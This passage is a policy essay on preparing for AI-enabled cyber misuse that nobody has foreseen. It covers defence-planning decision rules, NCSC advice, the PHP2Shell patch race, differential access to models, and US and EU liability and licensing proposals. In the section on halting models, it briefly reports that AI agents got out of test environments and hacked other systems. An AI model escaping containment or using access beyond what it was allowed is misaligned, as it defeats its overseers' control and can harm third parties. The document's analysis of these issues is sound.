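specific plan: 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 90*p*

general plan: 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 10*p*.

The specific plan has the lower expected loss only when 80*p* is greater than 50, so *p* must be above 62.5%. The company therefore does not need an exact value for *p*, but it does have to judge whether *p* is above 62.5%, which depends on how much it has failed to imagine. If its listed attack is as broad as "someone exploits an old flaw in a system connected to the internet", *p* may well be above 62.5%, because so many recorded attacks fit that description. *p* is probably not that high if the company has listed a single method used by a single group.

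A company that cannot judge *p* at all could choose the plan whose largest possible *regret* is smallest. Regret is the difference between a plan's loss and the better plan's loss in the same event. If the listed attack comes, the general plan has a regret of 40 − 10 = 30. If another attack comes, the specific plan has a regret of 100 − 50 = 50. The general plan's largest regret is smaller, so the company would choose that plan.

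The regret rule works without probabilities, but ignoring them can be expensive. If the listed attack were 99% likely, the rule would still select the general plan, even though that plan would lose about $40 million on average and the specific plan about $11 million. The rule suits a company that has no idea which attack is coming or that could not survive its worst mistake.

Both rules also assume that the company knows all four losses, although two of them concern attacks that nobody has described. The general plan's loss of 50 is the easier of the two to estimate. The company can switch off its control system during a drill and time how long staff take to restore the supply by hand. That time will be roughly right for any attack that disables the same system. The specific plan's loss of 100 is closer to a guess, because no drill can measure how badly the plan would do against attacks it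 was not designed for.

The company can probably divide its money between the two plans. If losses changed in proportion to spending, putting 37.5% into the specific plan and the rest into the general one would cut the largest regret from 30 to about 19. Real losses rarely change that evenly, because half a backup system may be worth nothing. But if the company can afford the most useful parts of both plans, it has no reason to choose only one.

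### What agencies advise

Most of what national cybersecurity agencies recommend belongs to the general plan. On December 1, 2026, after OpenAI's models had solved the Zero Energy range, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thinks any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. It also thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, particularly those below its basic standards. Open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, so the agency expects them to reach comparable ability during 2027.

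The agency's advice begins with the systems that an outsider can reach over the internet. Organisations should disconnect any that do not need to be online. For the rest, they should ask whether they know what they have exposed, whether they are maintaining it fast enough, whether they can detect suspicious activity, and whether they can isolate and recover the system. None of these questions refers to a particular attack. The agency wants organisations to install security updates, or patches, "within hours (rather than days)". If they cannot scan, patch or monitor an old system that faces the internet, they should plan to remove it, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in.

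Other advice from 2026 is similar. National Technology's *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to "update by default" and to replace or shield systems that no longer receive updates. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* adds that they should assume intruders are already inside and use several layers of protection, so that one failure does not expose everything. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* recommends dividing networks into segments for the same reason. It also suggests that leaders ask what happened in their organisation's last incident rehearsal.

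This advice still assumes that attackers come in from outside through a computer system. The North Korean operatives who got programming jobs had valid accounts and company laptops, so faster patching would not have kept them out. Dividing the network and limiting who can open sensitive files would at least have restricted what they could reach.

According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC says the advice is not new. Repeating it may not change much if organisations have heard it for years without following it. Some lack the money, and others hesitate because a security change can break the system it is meant to protect. That risk is also a large part of why defenders struggle to use AI as freely as attackers do.

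### Why attackers can use AI more freely

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a September 2026 blog post in which Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, explained this imbalance. An attack has a clear outcome, so an AI agent can tell whether it worked and try again if it failed. Defenders often have no such signal. A quiet network may be well protected, not yet attacked, or already breached by an intruder who is hiding.

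Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. As an invented example, suppose an attacking agent fails 99 times in 100, while a defending agent makes a harmful change once in 100. After 1,000 actions each, the attacker has broken into ten systems and wasted a little computing on the other 990 attempts. The defender has made 990 good changes and caused ten failures on systems that people were using. Although the defending agent is far more reliable, its owner has to explain the failures. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that shut down the same systems, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

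Chismon concludes that a person still has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. He suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise intelligence reports for human analysts. For anything more ambitious, the NCSC asks defenders to consider how many systems an action would affect, how much damage it could do, how critical those systems are, how predictable the result is and whether they could reverse it. The agency is building its own AI defences for government networks and critical infrastructure under the name Cyber Shield. Chismon nevertheless calls safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem and warns organisations not to wait for it.

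The argument is strongest for actions on live systems. Defenders can use AI much more freely to look for flaws in source code, because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time but does not interrupt service. Martin reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Horne also said that the team behind Linux, an operating system that runs on many servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix protects users only after they install it, and installing it raises the same problem of changing a live system.

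### The race to patch PHP

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let attackers run programs on a web server without logging in. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that auditors had noticed one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and each proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The small security team could not agree on a fix, and the work repeatedly stalled.

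In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Calif, working partly with AI, developed working attacks, which made the flaws look more serious. The researchers reported the flaws on August 11. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, also found them during their own audits. If several friendly teams could find the same flaws within months, hostile ones probably could too.

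The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, then had about ten weeks to prepare a fix and share it privately with the companies that distribute PHP. The secrecy broke down at the end. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. Rumours spread on social media on October 19, and Calif mistakenly published a video that revealed more details. The Foundation says another company, Chainguard, then released the fix before the agreed time, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it. The Foundation had already moved its announcement a day earlier.

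Attackers can work out where a flaw is by comparing the patched version of a program with the old one. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the patch's release. Meanwhile, according to InfoQ, website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether it had installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. One scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, about 15%, used versions too old to receive the fix. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never get the fix.

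The feared wave of hacked websites did not arrive that month. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October. Whittaker writes that defenders largely averted the wave, while Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether they overreacted. The quiet outcome does not settle the question, because either a good response or an exaggerated threat could explain it. But attackers did try to break in, and owners can reverse a day-long shutdown but not the theft of a customer database. Disconnecting was therefore a reasonable choice for many owners, even if the danger later proved smaller than they feared.

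The case also shows a limit of fast patching. Even an organisation that installed the fix within an hour had been vulnerable for four days after the first recorded attempt. During those days it had to rely on measures that did not require knowing about the flaw, such as keeping systems off the internet, watching for unusual behaviour and being able to rebuild a server.

### When the patch does the damage

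Patching in a hurry can also cause harm. Martin reports Chismon's example of a patch that takes down a company's VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach its network from outside. A faulty update does much wider damage when it reaches millions of computers at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

An organisation has to weigh the risk of being attacked while it tests a patch against the risk that an untested patch causes an outage. Suppose that 2% of patches would cause a $1 million outage, and that a day of testing would catch all of these. Testing then saves $20,000 per patch on average. If a successful attack would cost $5 million, the day of testing is worthwhile only when the chance of such an attack during that day is below 0.4%. These figures are invented, but in general, as AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a published flaw, an attack during testing becomes more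 likely and there is less reason to test first.

Organisations can also reduce the cost of a bad patch. If they install each patch on a few machines first and can quickly return to the old version, a fault may cost them $50,000 instead of $1 million. The full day of testing in the example would then be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was below 0.02%. An organisation that can recover from its own mistakes can therefore patch faster, and the same ability helps it recover from attacks.

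### Giving defenders a head start

AI developers can give defenders access to a powerful model before everyone else, a policy known as *differential access*. They can restrict access more tightly for more dangerous models. A developer might promote a weaker model to anyone who protects computer systems, offer a stronger one only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, and reserve the most dangerous for a few vetted teams.

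Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI at first withheld Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 from the public while software companies used them to find and fix flaws in their own products. The NCSC expected a wave of fixes to result and told organisations to prepare for it, starting with the devices at the edge of their networks and working inwards.

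Differential access works fairly well against unforeseen attacks. A defender with the model can search for weaknesses that nobody has listed, and fixing one protects against every attacker who would have used it. But the search covers only the systems and kinds of weakness that someone thinks to examine, so it would not have found the hiring fraud.

One objection is that a private company decides who counts as a defender. Large software companies are easy to identify and check, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or a hospital in a poor country, may never be invited. Independent researchers who are denied access to a model are also less able to counter attackers who have a similar one. Developers can partly answer this objection by choosing defenders whose work protects others. Most website owners could do little with an advanced model, but they benefit when PHP's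 maintainers fix a flaw.

The head start is also short. If open-weight models are four to six months behind, defenders have about that long to find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them. The PHP fix took ten weeks from report to release, and if Cisco Talos is right, it won't help half of the vulnerable systems. Rescorla thinks the situation now favours attackers and may do so for some time, despite progress in using AI to secure software. Early access still seems worth having, because without it attackers and defenders would get the model on the same day.

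### Where resilience falls short

General protection is expensive and usually appears to achieve nothing. Spare equipment earns no money in a normal year, and a company that buys it has higher costs than a competitor that does not. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (November 2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience. A bank can keep engineers on duty to install patches at night, but a village council with one part-time technician would need more staff to patch within hours.

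Weak organisations also put stronger ones at risk. When an intruder breaks into a contractor holding fifty clients' data, all fifty may suffer, however much they spent on their own protection. Bernardi and colleagues point out that adapting to AI often requires institutions that can solve such collective problems. They also note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm.

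A more basic limit is that some harms cannot be undone. The criminal who extorted at least 17 organisations in 2025 threatened to publish their files instead of encrypting them. Backups, the standard remedy for ransomware, were no help against that threat. Measures that look general can prove to be designed for the previous kind of attack. In a biological attack, good hospitals and fast vaccine production could save many lives, but not those of people who died before help arrived. Bernardi and colleagues also worry about social damage that becomes permanent if nobody stops it early.

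Suppose instead that the unlisted attack on the water company does damage that nobody can repair, so the general plan loses 90 rather than 50. The specific plan now has the lower expected loss whenever the listed attack is more than 25% likely. Its largest regret is 10, compared with 30 for the general plan, so both rules can favour the specific plan. The case for general resilience therefore depends on being able to recover, and it is weakest for irreparable disasters, which are the ones people most want to prevent.

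Defenders have to spend more on avoiding disasters that cannot be undone, even though avoidance usually requires a better idea of what is coming. A few avoidance measures work even when defenders cannot predict the attack. For example, a hospital cannot take back medical records once someone has published them, but it can delete the ones it no longer needs so that no attacker can steal them from its computers.

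## What can regulation require when the harm cannot be named in advance?

Hospitals and town councils bear much of the cost of preparing for unknown attacks, although they did not build the models that attackers use. Legislators can move some of that cost to developers, but they have to act on thin evidence, because models improve quickly while evidence about their dangers emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

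Waiting to regulate is less attractive when the misuse is unforeseen. If a danger is already listed, researchers can run larger trials in the meantime and make their estimates more precise. They don't run trials of a misuse that nobody has described, so the first evidence of it may come only after it has harmed people.

### What the law counts as foreseeable

Most of the relevant laws limit developers' duties to harms that someone could have foreseen. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", which is close to circular. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act regulates "systemic risk", which includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and security.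 The word "actual" covers harms that have happened, even if nobody could have predicted them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

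Negligence law lets people sue those whose carelessness hurt them, without listing the possible harms in advance. In the 1932 British case that founded the modern law, Lord Atkin said people must avoid acts they can "reasonably foresee would be likely to injure your neighbour".

"Foreseeable" covers more than "foreseen" in all three. A court considers what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected, so a misuse can be foreseeable even if no developer's threat model includes it. The drug-discovery company in North Carolina had never thought of reversing its software, but arms-control specialists had considered such misuse, and a court might decide that a careful company would have consulted one.

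What counts as reasonable depends partly on what other companies do. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Companies that hardly look for misuse could argue that little of it was foreseeable. An American court rejected a similar argument in the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugs without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

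Courts also tend to give more weight to the kind of harm than to how it happened. In 1963 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the claim of a boy burned by an exploding paraffin lamp. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from an unattended lamp were predictable. By that reasoning, a developer could not easily argue that harm was unforeseeable just because an attacker broke into a network in a new way. It would have a better defence if the kind of harm were new.

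Two lawsuits over one fire show that whether a harm counts as foreseeable can depend on the evidence presented. In 1951 a ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and molten metal from welding on a wharf set it alight. The wharf's owner lost its claim in 1961, because the trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire won their claim in 1966, on evidence that a competent engineer would have known of a small risk. The wharf's owner had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, since its own workers were doing the welding. A hacked company that sues an AI developer would have a similar problem, because if the attack was easy to predict, the company should have patched its server.

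Hostile actors also make it harder to hold developers liable, because courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime. New York legislators addressed this in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025. Harm by a human attacker would have counted against a developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the developer's, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The state later replaced that version with one closer to California's law.

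The person responsible for an unforeseeable misuse is the attacker, who may be in North Korea or may never be identified. If nobody can hold the attacker to account and the developer was not careless, the victim usually bears the loss.

### Which legal tools need a named harm?

Legislators have other tools, some of which depend much less on foresight. The table lists the main examples and their status in early December 2026.

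| Tool | Does someone have to name the harm first? | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of dangers with thresholds | Yes | California's SB 53 | In force |
| Duty to search for unlisted risks | No | EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary to sign |
| Incident reporting | Only the outcome, if the law is well drafted | EU AI Act; New York's RAISE Act | In force; due in January 2027 |
| Outside evaluators | No, but they test what they think of | White House accord; SAFE AI Act | Nonbinding; discussion draft |
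| Liability and insurance | Often the kind of harm, not the method | EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after December 9 |
| Approval before release | No, but the approver needs a standard | MONITOR Act | Before Congress |
| Power to halt a model | Depends on what triggers it | EU AI Act | In force since August |

### Lists and thresholds

Legislators like lists of specific harms because they are enforceable. Both a developer and a judge can tell whether the developer has tested for help with biological weapons. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

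The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bring a similar list into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with other members on July 23 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The July text uses California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" and the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and counts only assistance that is not publicly available.

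Lists of this kind are less rigid than they look, because a broad entry such as "cyberattack" covers methods not yet invented. The other conditions exclude more. The criminal who extorted at least 17 organisations in 2025 directed the work personally and demanded sums in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, well below the threshold. Two thousand such attacks costing $500,000 each would do $1 billion of damage, but they would not be a single incident. The July text restored the single-incident condition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two sponsors, had left it out.

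The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later training, and lets the responsible official raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers keep getting more ability from the same computing power, the threshold will need to fall. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote on December 4 that the company had used less than 10²⁶ calculations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of the bill's threshold, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less than that.

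The July text's test for a developer's precautions is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Experts can at least debate those estimates for a listed danger, but an unlisted misuse is left out of the calculation, which has the same effect as setting its risk to zero.

### A duty to keep looking

A law can require developers to search for risks without naming those risks in advance. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to this. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also run a process to identify other systemic risks, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined,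 but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. The nine topics it requires a developer's safety framework to cover include risk thresholds, outside assessment, cybersecurity and updates to the framework, but not a search for dangers that have no threshold. This is a large omission, since developers promise almost nothing on the subject in their existing frameworks.

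A duty to search for possible misuses is hard to enforce, because a regulator can check that a search took place but not that it was complete. A developer could comply by holding a single afternoon workshop. The regulator could ask who took part and how long they had. It could also commission a second team from other professions, such as recruiters and fraud investigators, and compare the results. If in a week that team found a dozen plausible misuses that the developer had missed, the developer's search was poor. Penalizing a developer for a poor search seems fairer than penalizing it for failing to predict a particular crime.

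### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reporting can help later targets, even though it does not prevent the first attack. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours.

The value of these rules for unforeseen misuse depends on how the law defines an incident. The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes harm reportable if it results from a catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable. Read literally, this excludes the unforeseeable harms that a regulator most needs to hear about. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, such as a death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, when an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. Such reports can alert a regulator to misuse that nobody anticipated.

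Reports of near misses would be even more useful, because they arrive before anyone is hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws require actual harm before an incident must be reported, while the Great American AI Act draft did not. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also makes theft of a model's weights reportable whether or not the thief has used them. None of these rules helps much with open-weight models, whose developers have no usage logs.

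### Evaluators inside and outside

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the underlying accord with the White House as nonbinding, so a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

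*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would make outside evaluation compulsory. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

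Government evaluators have a clear advantage in assessing unforeseen misuse because they can draw on classified knowledge of what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do, which a private verifier may not have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five leading laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one run by a new private industry. But it warns that a check before release would be limited by the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department agency that would run it.

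Supporters of private verifiers think governments cannot write good enough rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The July text of the FRONTIER Act follows this approach. A verifier would propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them current. It could lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete or if models it had verified proved inadequately protected.

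This frees legislators from choosing the tests, which is attractive when nobody knows what to test for. But holding verifiers accountable for results works badly when bad results are rare. Suppose a careless verifier approves 20 models a year and one in a thousand of them leads to a catastrophe. On average, it would keep its licence for 50 years before a catastrophe exposed it. Meanwhile, developers would have a reason to prefer a lenient verifier. The July text bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

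### Liability and insurance

American states moved away from liability after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have let the state sue developers over severe harms. Later bills in California, New York and Michigan concentrated instead on published safety protocols (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Liability returned to the debate in October 2026, when a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

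*Strict liability* makes a defendant pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. It appeals to people who worry about unforeseen misuse because nobody has to list the harms in advance. A developer that must pay for any harm has a reason to look for harms itself, and it knows more about its model than a legislator does.

Strict liability often still depends on foresight. In 1993 the House of Lords ruled that a tannery was not liable for spilled solvent that had seeped into a public water supply. The rule it applied was strict, but nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, but generally exempts them if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the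 defect. A developer might well use that defence for an ability that no known test would have found.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability would cover misuse only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer, because a criminal who orders an agent to break into a hospital intends the break-in.

Liability can also fail to deter very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a $30 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. That reduces society's expected loss by $100 million, so the precaution is worth buying. But a company worth $20 billion can lose at most that much, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $20 million, and the threat of liability would not persuade it to spend $30 million.

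Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. US nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool for larger losses, in return for a cap on what they owe. An insurer that covers the whole loss will want its customer to take the precaution. But insurers need to know which precautions matter, and for an unlisted misuse they have no past claims and no scenario to price. They would probably either charge a large premium for uncertainty or exclude whatever they had not thought of. Such an exclusion would leave the victims of a new misuse no better off than they are now.

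Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they follow the official rules. This *safe harbour* gives companies certainty, but it removes their financial reason to look for dangers the rules leave out. The Institute for Security and Technology describes liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop that would create consequences for failing to meet other duties. It adds that someone still has to turn that principle into a workable standard.

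There is a serious case against making developers pay for all harm from misuse. Software companies do not usually pay when a burglar plans a crime with their maps or spreadsheets. A company that must pay for unforeseeable crimes may also withdraw useful products or stop publishing open weights. Liability seems easier to defend where the developer released a model despite a warning, or failed to look for risks as a careful company would have. That is fairly close to ordinary negligence, with a higher standard of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing such a duty of care in September.

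### Approving and halting models

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime, which would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

Requiring approval shifts the burden of proof to the developer, but the official who gives it has the same tests as everyone else. If the standard were proof that nobody could misuse the model, no general-purpose model would pass. If it were a good score on a set of named tests, approval would still cover only the dangers on a list, though with a stronger penalty. Drug regulation is a more workable precedent. Regulators approve a drug without knowing all its side effects, require the maker to keep watching for them, and can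 withdraw the drug later. Similar provisional permission would work well for closed models, although hostile actors, unlike side effects, adapt to the regulator's tests.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so release is the law's last chance to make much difference to it. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before an open-weight release than before the release of an equally capable closed model, even though doing so puts a heavier burden on developers who share their work.

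Governments can also act after a model is released. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research. These incidents were accidents, not misuse, but the outcome will affect how much the Commission can learn about models before hostile actors get access to them.

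In American proposals, the conditions under which the government may act matter more than the powers it would have. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the conditions in a confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated and Politico published in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it.

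The draft lets the government stop a model only for harms under three listed headings. If a hostile actor found a new way to cause a disaster that fitted none of them, the government would have no power under the draft to act. A better rule would allow a halt on credible evidence of severe harm of any kind, with a short time limit and a quick appeal to a court. That would give officials more discretion, and they would sometimes misuse it or simply be wrong. A mistaken halt could also cut off the hospitals and security teams that rely on the model, but an order that expires after a few days would limit the damage.

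The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem. If open-weight models stay four to six months behind the best closed ones, anyone will be able to download models as strong as today's best well before the delayed measures apply.

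Regulators can limit the pace of AI development without naming a specific harm in advance. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed related measures in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants the government to be able to block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Under his proposal, a developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

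A delay helps defenders whatever the attack turns out to be, provided they use the time. PHP's maintainers needed about ten weeks to prepare one fix, which falls within Amodei's range. But the proposed delay applies to building the next model, so it would slow the arrival of new abilities without necessarily keeping existing ones from attackers.

### Who should have to prove what?

Supporters of precaution want developers to show that a model is safe enough before people use it. Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. Supporters of an evidence-first approach want rules only after harm has been demonstrated. They can point out that laws against hacking and fraud already apply to criminals who use AI, and that rules for imagined dangers tend to stay in force after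 the fears behind them have faded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the US government opposed state AI rules because it feared overregulation would discourage development.

If tests cannot prove a model safe, neither requiring proof of danger to block a release nor requiring proof of safety to allow one works on its own. Suppose that ten of every 100 new models make possible some serious misuse that nobody listed in advance, and that open-ended testing exposes three of the ten and never raises a false alarm. Under the first rule, developers will release 97 models, seven of them dangerous. Under the second, they will release none, and the public will lose the benefit of 90 harmless models. A clean test result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%, so neither side should treat it as settling the matter.

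Most advocates of precaution in Congress seem to want something weaker than proof. Maloy said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. A regulator can check whether a developer searched seriously for possible harms, gave outsiders access and prepared to withdraw the model, even though the developer cannot show that its search found everything.

The evidence-first approach is strongest for attacks that victims can recover from. Most recorded misuse has exploited familiar weaknesses, so rules based on past incidents would address much of it. The approach is weakest when the first instance of a misuse is a disaster. It also depends on evidence that is mostly held by developers. Someone who wants rules to follow the evidence should therefore support compulsory reporting and outside access, since without them governments may not learn of a danger until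 it has done harm.

Evidence of ability can also change policy before there is evidence of harm. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the White House after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. A demonstration of the model's cybersecurity abilities affected them more than years of forecasts had.

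Critics of these laws also allege *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's November plan. On this view, large companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act's July text partly addresses that objection by exempting smaller companies from its main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. But a hostile actor may use a model from an exempt company.

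Safety advocates make nearly the opposite complaint, that companies ask for weak rules to avoid strong ones. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft served its business interests and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". The July version of the FRONTIER Act drew a related objection because it would have overridden some state laws. The advocacy group ARI said the override would have taken effect at once, while the private verifiers meant to replace state oversight would have taken years to establish. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

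The limits of testing make regulatory capture a greater danger with AI than in many other industries. An inspector can measure the lead in drinking water without relying on the water company's opinion, but an official who asks whether a model has undiscovered misuses must rely on expert judgement, and many of the experts work for the developers or hope to. That is a reason for the government to choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. It is not evidence that the dangers are invented, because a company can benefit from a rule that is also needed.
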